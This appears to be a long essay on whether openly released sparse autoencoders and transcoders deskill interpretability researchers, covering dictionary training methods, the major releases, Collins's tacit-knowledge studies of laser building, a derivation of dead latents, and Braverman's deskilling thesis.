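# Does releasing pretrained sparse autoencoders and transcoders deskill the researchers who use them?

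## Released dictionaries and the worry about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. In a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, these numbers are the activations, lists of values that the model computes for each token at each layer. Since 2023 researchers have relied heavily on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to interpret them. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds a list of activations from a few active units out of many thousands, and researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept. A transcoder is a similar network. The set of directions that either network learns is called its dictionary, and "dictionary" can also mean the trained network itself.

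Large sets of good dictionaries are expensive to train, so several groups have trained them and put them online for free. Researchers can now do a good deal of interpretability work without training a dictionary. This raises the question of whether enough people will still know enough about training to diagnose, retrain and improve the released ones.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main sublayers. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information from earlier layers to later ones. The MLP contains neurons, units whose activation is a single number, and the obvious way to interpret a model is to look at what each neuron responds to.

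Neurons often respond to unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. When Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

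Superposition is the usual explanation for why neurons are hard to read. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the underlying hypothesis that activations break down into independent features, or concepts, each a direction in activation space. Only a few features are active at a time, but there are more of them than the space has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so a model that stores more features must let them overlap, and each neuron then takes part in many features. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the great interest in SAEs to their ability to separate these overlapping features.

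In late 2026 researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this account. Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, including some that Cammarata helped produce, and estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) regretted that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to commercial models with undisclosed architectures, but expected at least some of the work to transfer.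 The dispute matters for deskilling because dictionaries exist to get round unreadable neurons, so if neurons are readable, fewer researchers need dictionaries, whether they train them or download them.

### What an SAE and a transcoder compute

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a list *x* of *n* activations into a much longer list *f(x)* of *M* numbers, nearly all of them zero. This is the sparse code. The decoder uses those numbers as weights in a sum of *M* directions, and the sum should come out close to *x*. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as

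$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. The function *σ* sets negative or small values to zero. Each column of *W_dec* is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of *f(x)*, called a latent, is the amount of that direction in the given activations.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

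$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the number of active latents multiplied by a coefficient *λ*. Without that penalty, an SAE with more latents than inputs could copy *x* perfectly, and we would learn nothing from it. Raising *λ* lowers L0, the average number of latents active on a token, which tends to make the code easier to read and the reconstruction worse. Nobody has a formula for the right balance, and Lieberum and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of what makes an SAE good.

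SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' values (an L1 penalty) instead of the number of active latents. TopK SAEs keep the *K* largest latents and zero the rest, so they need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for an eight-billion-parameter model that turn 4,096 activations into 65,536 latents, of which training allows 50 or 100 to be active.

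A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It takes the activations that enter an MLP sublayer and tries to reproduce what the MLP sends out. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give its reconstruction error as

$$L_{TC} = \lVert y_{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(f(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

where *y_MLP(x)* is the MLP's true output. An SAE therefore describes what is present at one point in the model, and a transcoder gives a sparse stand-in for a piece of the computation. The stand-in is useful for tracing how one part of a model drives another: once a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents in different layers becomes linear, and the contribution of one to the other is a matter of arithmetic. Some transcoders also carry a skip connection, an extra matrix that handles the part of the MLP that behaves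 linearly and leaves the latents to explain the rest. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds a caution, that a transcoder which predicts the MLP's output well may do so by shortcuts the original circuit does not use.

### What a release contains and what a user does with it

A release consists mainly of files of trained weights, with one dictionary for each chosen place in the model. A suite covers many layers or sizes, and usually offers each dictionary at several widths and L0 values. Producers add evaluation statistics, tutorial notebooks and often a web demonstration. They differ in how much they disclose about training. Deng and colleagues used in-house pretraining data, so outsiders cannot repeat the run, whereas He and colleagues trained on a public text collection and released their training code with the weights.

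Loading a dictionary takes a few lines of code. The model page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* shows how to do it with SAELens, an open-source library, by naming the release and the dictionary. Researchers can also use Neuronpedia, an open-source website, to search more than 50 million latents and other directions without writing code, either by description or by running a text through a model. Each latent has a page with the passages that activate it most strongly.

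Deng and colleagues describe a contrastive method to find a latent for a given behaviour. The researcher collects examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not, passes the activations from both sets through the encoder, and ranks the latents by the difference in average activation. In another method, a stronger language model reads the passages that activate each latent and writes a short description of what they share.

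Once a researcher has a latent, steering the model with it is simple and doesn't change the model's weights. The researcher replaces the residual stream *h* with *h + αd*, where *d* is the latent's direction in the dictionary. A positive *α* strengthens the latent's concept and a negative one suppresses it. Deng and colleagues give the example of a Qwen model that switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. They ranked the latents by activation on the faulty answer, found a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English.

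Tracing circuits requires transcoders. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) used 163,840-latent transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen had released for Qwen-3 models. To test whether a latent matters, a researcher changes its value in the sparse code from *z* to *z′*, adds the decoded difference, *W_dec(z′ − z)*, to the MLP's output during the model's run, and checks how the answer changes. Neuronpedia also runs circuit-tracer, an open library that draws the chain of latents behind an answer as a graph. Given a short mapping file, recent versions accept any model in a widely used software format if someone has already trained dictionaries for that model.

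Developers can also recommend which dictionary to use. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduced its second suite, recommended residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for steering. For circuits, it recommended transcoders with skip connections, and narrower ones when compute is limited. Such advice saves users much trial and error, but it also means they need not learn why those settings work.

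### The releases and the reasons for them

The first small open dictionaries came from researchers who wanted to work on an application of dictionaries and had none to use. In late 2023, Marks and Mueller's *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* released two sets for the MLP outputs of Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, along with the training code. Their other reasons for releasing them were reproducibility and the fact that "each dictionary takes some effort to train". They reasonably rated the dictionaries as decent but not amazing, since in one set only 10–20% of the latents ever activated. The rest were dead latents, which waste part of the dictionary. Marks and Mueller expected other researchers to start projects with these dictionaries and swap in better ones later.

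In February 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released 12 SAEs of about 25,000 latents each, one per layer. GPT-2 small is an old and weak model, but interpretability researchers had studied it so much that it served as a common test case. Bloom also released the training code, shared the advice that had made training faster, and suggested small projects through which newcomers could "upskill", such as looking for latents that fire together or for misleading latent pages. Newcomers could do these projects with a released dictionary, without training one themselves. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* released SAEs for the same model's attention outputs around the same time, intended to help related research already under way.

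Google DeepMind released SAEs on a larger scale than before with Gemma Scope, which it announced on 31 July 2024 as a way of "helping the safety community shed light on the inner workings of language models". The main release held more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0 separately. They covered every layer and sublayer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and selected layers of the 27-billion one. The release also included one set of transcoders. Training took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues said they released the weights because the expense of a comprehensive suite limited what researchers outside industry could attempt, and free weights would make "more ambitious safety and interpretability research easier for the community".

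Three months later, He and colleagues at Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes released Llama Scope. It had 256 dictionaries for the 32 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B: SAEs at three places in each layer plus a transcoder, all in two widths. They released the suite with the aim of "reducing the need for redundant SAE training", and hoped that a shared set would become a common language for comparing findings. In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* introduced SAEs for a single layer of each model. These SAEs were by-products of Goodfire's commercial interpretability service, and the company released them to "accelerate progress in interpretability research".

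Before Gemma Scope 2, the team behind the first suite had become less enthusiastic about SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples, and linear probes, simple classifiers applied directly to activations, did better. They stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs and speculated that the field was putting too much effort into them, but kept SAEs as one tool among others. Even so, on 19 December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which it believed to be the largest open set of interpretability tools from any AI lab. The suite has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and chat versions, as well as dictionaries that span several layers at once. McDougall and colleagues wrote that the open-source research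 built on the first suite had encouraged them to make a second.

New suites have continued to appear in 2026. Qwen-Scope, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in May, has 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each group covers every layer of its model, for a total of 544 SAEs. Deng and colleagues offered it as an open foundation for "community-driven interpretability research" and as a practical tool for developers who want to correct a model's behaviour. Individuals have also released dictionaries for recent models. David Chanin published SAEs for Gemma 4 (*Gemma 4 SAEs*), Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* describes SAEs for all 60 layers of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, with labels for 50 selected latents in each. People are still training dictionaries, but we can't tell from these releases whether the number of people able to do so has grown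 or shrunk.

Producers have begun to release other trained tools in the same way. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which presents a tool that describes activations in plain English. They also released the training code and trained versions for popular open models.

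### The worry as an argument

The producers cite cost, access, speed and a shared point of reference as reasons for releasing dictionaries. They treat repeated training as an expense to avoid, and Llama Scope is the most open about this, describing such training as redundant. The worry is that some of that training also gave researchers practice. Each dictionary fits a particular place in a particular model, and new models arrive every few months, so the field needs people who can keep training dictionaries. If most researchers only download them, only a few groups may keep the skill, and those groups' priorities can change, as Google DeepMind's did.

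Nobody appears to have published a full argument for this worry, a direct reply to it, or a study that counts the people able to train a good dictionary before and after the large releases. There are only scattered remarks made for other purposes. For instance, Lieberum and colleagues listed learning to train SAEs "at scale efficiently and well" among the field's open problems, then released a suite that lets others use SAEs without solving that problem. The argument below is a reconstruction with four premises.

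1. Training a dictionary well takes know-how that papers and released weights do not carry.
2. Free dictionaries lead people who would have trained their own not to.
3. People without the know-how cannot diagnose, retrain or improve dictionaries.
4. Know-how, once thinned out, is slow to rebuild, and the loss outweighs the time saved.

The argument depends on all of these premises. If know-how is easy to pass on in writing, for example, it hardly matters how many people practise at any one time.

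Some evidence of unwritten know-how comes from the people who produce dictionaries. Bloom recalled that avoiding both dead latents and latents that fire too often had felt like "a bit of an art form", and credited the improvement to advice from Anthropic and other researchers. But Bloom then wrote the advice down and published the code, which suggests that at least some of this know-how can be recorded.

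Whether free dictionaries displace practice in training them depends on who downloads them. Marks and Mueller trained theirs because there were none to use, and researchers doing similar work today would probably download them instead. Lieberum and colleagues had in mind people outside industry who could never have paid to train a comprehensive suite, and who therefore lose no practice by receiving one. If free dictionaries displace any practice, it is in small training runs, which were always affordable. Bloom put the cost of a 20-hour run on GPT-2 small at about $10.

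The claim that users cannot diagnose faults combines abilities that a user may have separately. Marks and Mueller suspected that a cluster of very frequent latents had produced "deceptively good-looking statistics" in one of their sets, and a user who looked only at the summary table could have taken that set for the better one. But the cluster was visible in a plot of how often each latent fires, which a user can read without having trained anything, though retraining is a harder test.

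The last premise claims both that the skill takes a long time to rebuild and that it matters, but a skill might be slow to rebuild and still matter little if dictionaries are becoming less important, as Cammarata's case for readable neurons would imply. Smith and colleagues' results with probes also suggest this, though less strongly, since they tested only one task and still use SAEs. Losing the skill would matter more if researchers keep building on dictionaries, and the new suites for the Qwen and Gemma models suggest that many intend to.

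## What a person who can train a dictionary knows

The first premise is that training takes know-how that can't be learned from papers and weights. One way to test it is to follow a training run and ask, at each choice, what a newcomer could look up. The two Gemma Scope reports describe training on a large scale, and Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes it on a scale that one person could manage.

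### A training run, choice by choice

The trainer begins by running the language model over a large body of text and saving its activations at a chosen place. Lieberum and colleagues did this in each layer for the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. They trained their narrowest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and their widest on 16 billion. They discarded the activations on padding and on the markers that open and close a text. For a chat model, they also discarded those on the fixed wording that comes before the user's message. Those tokens are the same in every document, and their activations are so much larger than the rest that a few of them could dominate the squared error.

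For one place in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the saved activations for 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes. The team kept them because it wanted to rerun training on the same data with other sparsity settings, and it calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. The report suggests computing activations during training instead when disk space is short or when the trainer already knows the exact settings.

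Neighbouring tokens come from the same passage and resemble one another, so trainers shuffle the activations before forming batches. How thoroughly they need to shuffle is less clear. Lieberum and colleagues mixed activations in buckets of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but wrote that "this was not systematically checked" and invited others to look into it. McDougall and colleagues kept the method for the second suite. Bloom used a buffer of about 500,000 tokens, refilled and reshuffled whenever training had used half of it.

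Training a dictionary also requires attention to the scale of the raw activations, which differs by several orders of magnitude between layers. If the activations become ten times larger, the squared reconstruction error becomes a hundred times larger, while a sparsity penalty that counts active latents does not change. A coefficient *λ* that gives the right sparsity in one layer is therefore far too weak in a layer with much larger activations. Both Gemma Scope teams divided the activations by a fixed number so that their mean squared length was one, and undid the scaling in the weights after training.

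Bloom had a milder version of this problem. GPT-2's activations grow from layer to layer, and an L1 penalty grows in proportion to them, but Bloom used the same L1 coefficient on all 12 layers. Georg Lang pointed out that this amounted to a weaker push for sparsity in the later layers. L0 had risen from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth, and Bloom thought Lang's point would explain the trend.

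There is no formula for choosing a dictionary's width either. At a given L0, a wider dictionary reconstructs activations better, but a single latent in a narrow dictionary may split into several more specialised latents in a wider one. A wide dictionary may also use its extra latents for common combinations of concepts it already represents. Lieberum and colleagues said it was unclear whether this helps or hurts users, and released dictionaries with widths from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents so that others could study the question.

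The sparsity penalty needs a strength and a schedule. In the first suite the coefficient rose from zero to its full value over the first 10,000 training steps, and the team repeated training with several values of *λ* to get several L0s. McDougall and colleagues stretched the rise to 50,000 steps and changed the penalty to

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\star}}\left(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^{\star}\right)^2$$

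where *L₀*\* is the number of active latents that the trainer wants. With the older penalty a trainer had to search for the *λ* that happened to produce a given L0. With this one the trainer states the L0 directly, though knowing which L0 to ask for is a separate difficulty.

JumpReLU dictionaries learn a threshold for each latent. Moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged and occasionally changes it by one, so the ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Trainers instead estimate a gradient from the activations that fall in a narrow window around the threshold, whose width is set by the bandwidth *ε*. If the bandwidth is too small, the estimate is so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the dictionary is not sparse. If it is too large, the estimate is steady but biased, and the dictionary is sparse but reconstructs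 less well than it could. Lieberum and colleagues tried values across several layers and places in the model and found that 0.001 works well, and the second suite kept it. That value assumes normalised activations. On activations a hundred times larger, the same window would be far too narrow, so a newcomer who copied 0.001 but skipped the normalising might well end up with thresholds that never train.

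The learning rate also needs to start low. In both Gemma Scope suites, it began at a tenth of its final value and rose over the first 1,000 steps. Bloom justifies this kind of warm-up by citing Arthur Conmy's finding that it kept alive latents that otherwise died early in training. Both Gemma Scope teams initialized the decoder with random directions of length one, copied them into the encoder, and set the biases to zero. Bloom instead started the decoder's bias at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Anthropic had recommended this from the start, but Bloom's team "simply hadn't implemented it" earlier because it had many other ideas about what to improve.

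Bloom judged whether a trained dictionary was any good mainly from a histogram of how often each latent fires, on a logarithmic scale. In a healthy dictionary, most latents fire on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Latents that fire on more than one in 100 are dense, and Bloom found them mostly uninterpretable, although they help reconstruction a great deal. Dead latents pile up at the far left. Weakening the sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents dead but produces more dense ones, which is why Bloom spoke of an art form.

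That remark dates from early 2024, when the advice was changing by the week. Bloom had just cut a training run from 20 hours to about 3, and credited the warm-up, the geometric median and ghost gradients. Ghost gradients are an extra loss term for reviving dead latents, and Bloom's version later turned out to contain a bug. But the faster run also had half as many latents and under a third of the tokens, and Bloom had not tested the changes one at a time. Later training methods replaced some of this judgment with explicit formulas. The histograms in the first Gemma Scope report still showed a cluster of latents that fired very often. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on such latents, and found that an aggressive version removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

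### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

The claim that some of this skill cannot be taught in writing has a history outside AI. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which scientists use without being able to spell it out. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or do not, put into formulae, diagrams or instructions. This includes knowledge that could be written down but has not been.

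According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the sociologist Harry Collins wandered around the laboratories of the University of Essex in 1970 looking for a master's thesis topic, and ended up writing about a group that was trying to copy a new type of laser.

The TEA laser was a carbon dioxide laser that worked at ordinary air pressure, when others needed a near vacuum or at most about half an atmosphere. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. It was not expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines how other people learned to build one. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, interviewed their members, and then visited the five North American laboratories they had learned from.

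Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked in one. Even then, early attempts often failed because the laboratories with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One researcher needed previous experience to see that a rival laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, then thought insignificant. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One group found the shape impossible to make, but a British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, "both with complete success".

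Researchers deliberately left some details out of their articles. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article should show you have done the thing, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins did not rule out building the laser from published sources, since someone could always reinvent it.

The later paper follows Russian physicists' measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. No one in the West could repeat it for about 20 years, until a Glasgow group succeeded in 1999 after exchanging visits with the Moscow team. The Glasgow physicists used to accept a figure once a morning's runs agreed, but they learned from a Moscow visitor to keep making tiny adjustments for days before believing one. They also learned to judge by eye how much grease to leave on the thread that held the crystal. Collins calls the first kind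 of gap mismatched salience, when the expert does not realise that the learner needs telling and the learner does not know what to ask. Collins says such knowledge becomes routine when scientists come to understand what they were doing and can explain it, or when someone packages the procedure so that a user needs no skill.

Dictionary training partly fits this picture. Bloom's team had the advice about the geometric median in writing but overlooked it among other ideas, much as the laser builders overlooked the transformer. Arthur Conmy, who had found that learning-rate warm-up helps, was also one of Bloom's mentors, so some of the knowledge passed between people who worked together. But the comparison is limited because a dictionary is software. A trainer can publish all the code and settings, and anyone with the same model and data can run them unchanged, whereas a British group copied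 a working laser as exactly as it could and the copy did not work. Bloom also learned about ghost gradients from a public note. The laser comparison applies best when the model is new, because nobody has yet checked the published settings on it.

### What is written, what could be, and what takes practice

Most of the choices in a training run now have a published answer. Some answers come with a reason and the conditions under which they apply, which makes them much more useful than a number alone. The advice on storing activations includes when to ignore it, and the report that gives the bandwidth also describes what goes wrong when it is too large or too small. Someone training on a Gemma model could follow these instructions without having met anyone who wrote them. Training libraries go further and build such settings into their code.

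Other knowledge would fit in a paper but is often left out, most commonly the reasons for a choice. Lieberum and colleagues list a momentum setting of zero for their optimiser, which switches off its running average of past updates, but they don't explain it there. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes an earlier finding that suggests a plausible reason. When a latent has been silent for many steps, its stored average goes stale. If the latent then fires briefly, the stale average can produce an oversized update that silences it permanently. A reader of the recipe has to guess whether this was why Lieberum and colleagues set momentum to zero. McDougall and colleagues also state that they lengthened the penalty's warm-up from 10,000 to 50,000 steps, but they don't explain why.

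Failures are the other omission, though two papers include them. McDougall and colleagues wanted to start their multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. They first tried simply joining these together, but latents from different layers duplicated each other. They then worked out a way to skip latents in later layers that resembled ones already chosen, and described both attempts.

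Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, went further with a new design in which one latent can take both negative and positive values. They trained it at three places in each of two language models. In the residual stream of one of them, SmolLM3-3B, the full-width version collapsed repeatedly, and at its worst it reconstructed activations much less well than guessing their average would have. Starting with small thresholds and resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented this. Wieciech and colleagues published the diagnosis and the starting values for each place. If they had published only their recommended settings, the next person to try the design could have met the collapse with no warning. They also included the failed runs in their compute total of about 4,000 hours on one type of machine. This is close to Collins's proposal that experimenters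 report how many attempts a result took, so that others know how long to persevere.

The remaining skill is one that people may learn only by doing. Bloom expected that the learning rate, the penalty coefficient and the number of tokens would all need retuning on another model. A paper cannot list those values for a model that does not exist yet. It can describe how to search for them, and a computer can run the search, but someone still has to look at a disappointing run and decide which fault it has. The evidence that this judgement comes only from practice is thin, and is mostly remarks like Bloom's. Bloom also drew a diagram of the histogram to help readers recognise the faults, and said that dense and dead latents "tend to stick out".

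### A worked example: dead latents on AlphaFold3

Simon and colleagues provide the best-documented case of a fault that puzzled trainers and was later explained. They trained SAEs with the same design and settings on several kinds of model. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% were dead after training on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. A dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% of them dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts.

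The cause is present before training begins. At that point the biases are zero, and each latent *i* has an encoder vector *w_i*, which is a random direction of length one. Let *μ* be the average activation vector. The value that the latent computes for an activation vector *x*, before the step that enforces sparsity, splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The term *w_i · μ* is the same for every token, so only *w_i · (x − μ)* varies with the text. Suppose one of the activation's dimensions is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose random starting weight on that dimension is +0.01 gets a constant +10 and fires on every token, while one that starts at −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

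To see how many latents die this way, we need the typical size of each part. Let *σ* be the vector of standard deviations, one for each of the *d* dimensions, and define

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

so that *γ* measures how far the average activation outweighs the variation from token to token. When *d* is large, the projection of a fixed vector onto a random direction is close to a Gaussian variable whose standard deviation is the vector's length divided by √*d*. Across latents, then, the constant part has a standard deviation of ‖*μ*‖/√*d*. For a typical latent the varying part has a standard deviation, across tokens, of about ‖*σ*‖/√*d*.

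Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead if it never fires on 100,000 test tokens. In that many draws from a Gaussian, about one exceeds 4.26 standard deviations. A latent can therefore expect no rescue from any token if its constant part lies further below zero than that:

$$w_i \cdot \mu < -4.26\,\frac{\lVert \sigma \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing both sides by ‖*μ*‖/√*d* turns the left-hand side into a standard Gaussian variable *Z*, and *d* cancels:

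$$P(\text{dead}) = P\!\left(Z < -\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The formula gives about 0.001% dead at *γ* = 1, 8% at *γ* = 3, and 39% at *γ* = 15. The dead fraction can never pass 50%, because half of all random directions point towards the mean.

The formula covers only latents whose value never rises above zero. In a TopK SAE, a latent must also be among the *k* largest on at least one token to be alive. When the mean dominates, the same few latents, those best aligned with it, are selected on every token. If *k* is 64 and the dictionary has 8,192 latents, the same reasoning with a higher threshold gives a dead fraction of Φ(2.42 − 4.26/*γ*). At *γ* = 15, roughly AlphaFold3's value (GPT-2's is below 1), this gives 98%, which matches the share of latents that were dead at the start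 in the AlphaFold3 dictionary.

Simon and colleagues then computed *γ* for 454 pairs of a model and a layer, drawn from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Without fitting anything to the data, they compared *γ* with the share of dead latents in untrained SAEs. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put all cases in the same order, was 0.82 for latents that never rise above zero and 0.89 for those that never reach the top *k*. In some layers of protein models, 5–15% fewer latents died than the formula predicts, because real activations sometimes take more extreme values than a Gaussian would, which keeps a few latents alive. The researchers had to rescale each token's activations to a common size before computing *γ*. Without this step, the correlation in one image model had the wrong sign.

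Subtracting the mean removes the cause. If the encoder receives *x − μ*, each latent's value is *w_i · (x − μ)*, which varies around zero, so *γ* and the predicted death rate are both zero. In practice, the trainer sets the decoder's bias to the centre of the activations before training, because the SAE already subtracts that bias from its input. This adds no computation when the dictionary runs. On AlphaFold3, the share of dead latents at the start fell from 98% to under 5%. Centring also improved the dictionaries. With ESM3, a protein model, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts matched at least one latent. A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100, and an uncentred one four times as wide captured 73.

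Training can fix the problem on its own, because the bias can learn the mean, but it does so very slowly. A dead latent gets no gradient, so one whose value is always negative stays dead until the bias moves. The live latents learn to reproduce the mean long before the bias does, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. In three real models with a high *γ*, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance to the mean after 100,000 steps. AuxK, an extra loss that makes dead latents reconstruct the remaining error, helped when *γ* was moderate and much less when it was high. A trainer who treated the dead latents as a training problem and applied the usual remedies would have been working on the wrong problem.

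### What the example does to the premise

Centring was in print for about three years, but people used it inconsistently because nobody had explained when it mattered. By Simon and colleagues' account, Anthropic researchers started the bias at the mean in 2023 and then left the step out of later recipes, while an OpenAI team subtracted the mean and said only that it "helps training". Bloom justified using the geometric median on the general ground that it is sensible to start a parameter near its final value. Now that somebody has worked out when centring matters, a person who has never trained a dictionary can learn from a paper to take a sample of activations, compute *γ*, and know before a run whether to worry about it.

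Understanding this took practice on unfamiliar models. Centring changes very little on GPT-2 and Pythia, and Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried at this stage. A researcher who worked only with such models would have had no reason to suspect that centring mattered. Simon and colleagues themselves at first expected the large constant dimensions to distort the gradients during training, but found by experiment that the damage came earlier.

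Subtracting the mean does not always prevent dead latents. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extreme activations pull the mean far from the typical token. In one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring, 89% with the mean subtracted, and none with the geometric median subtracted. In Evo1, a genome model, 73% were still dead after centring. Almost all the variation in its activations lies in 4 of 4,096 directions, so latents that point elsewhere never reach the top *k*. Evo1 needs a different treatment that evens out the variation across directions. A newcomer who knew only to subtract the mean would have increased the number of dead latents in ModernBERT and left most latents dead in Evo1.

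Both Gemma Scope teams started the bias at zero. They also divided all activations by a fixed number, which does not change *γ* because it scales the mean and the variation equally. Simon and colleagues did not test Gemma, so we can't tell whether centring would have saved either team any latents. A user could measure *γ* on Gemma's activations in an afternoon, but would need a reason to think of doing so.

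The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Papers and code contain most of what someone needs to train a dictionary on a model similar to ones people have already worked on, and they contain more of it each year. They contain less of what is needed for a model that behaves differently, and nobody may have the missing knowledge yet. If so, the field needs people who are still training dictionaries and will notice when the usual settings fail. It may not need many of them. Simon and colleagues were three university researchers, and their standard dictionary of 8,192 latents was half as wide as the narrowest in the first Gemma Scope suite.

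## What counts as deskilling

The second premise is that free dictionaries lead people not to train their own. To test it, we need to know what would count as a loss. Deskilling can mean that a surgeon gets rusty, that schoolchildren never learn long division or that a trade dies out, and each of these losses needs its own evidence.

### Braverman's account and its critics

The modern debate began with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). It argued that most workers needed less and less skill, because employers were breaking skilled work into small operations that took little training. The standard academic view at the time was that new technology demanded ever more skill from workers.

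The argument goes back to Adam Smith's pin factory, where about eighteen operations, such as drawing, straightening and cutting the wire, were divided among workers. Smith thought that each worker would get better at a single task. In 1832 Charles Babbage pointed to a different gain for the owner. If one person makes the whole pin, the owner must hire someone skilled enough for the hardest operation and pay that wage for the easy ones too. If the work is divided, the owner pays the skilled wage only for the hardest operation. People who each know one step do the rest, and control of the whole process passes to management.

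According to *Sociocultural Systems*, Braverman distinguished splitting a craft into single tasks from the division of labour between crafts, which every known society has had. A baker can't build a table and a carpenter can't bake bread, but each knows a whole craft, unlike a worker who only cuts wire. A note in Braverman's book draws a similar line between skill and dexterity, quoting a dissertation by M. C. Kennedy. In Kennedy's account, a skilled cabinet maker can picture the finished piece and organise the tools and materials to produce it, while dexterity is only speed at a repeated motion. By this standard, a researcher could become very fast at loading dictionaries and ranking latents and still have no skill in making dictionaries.

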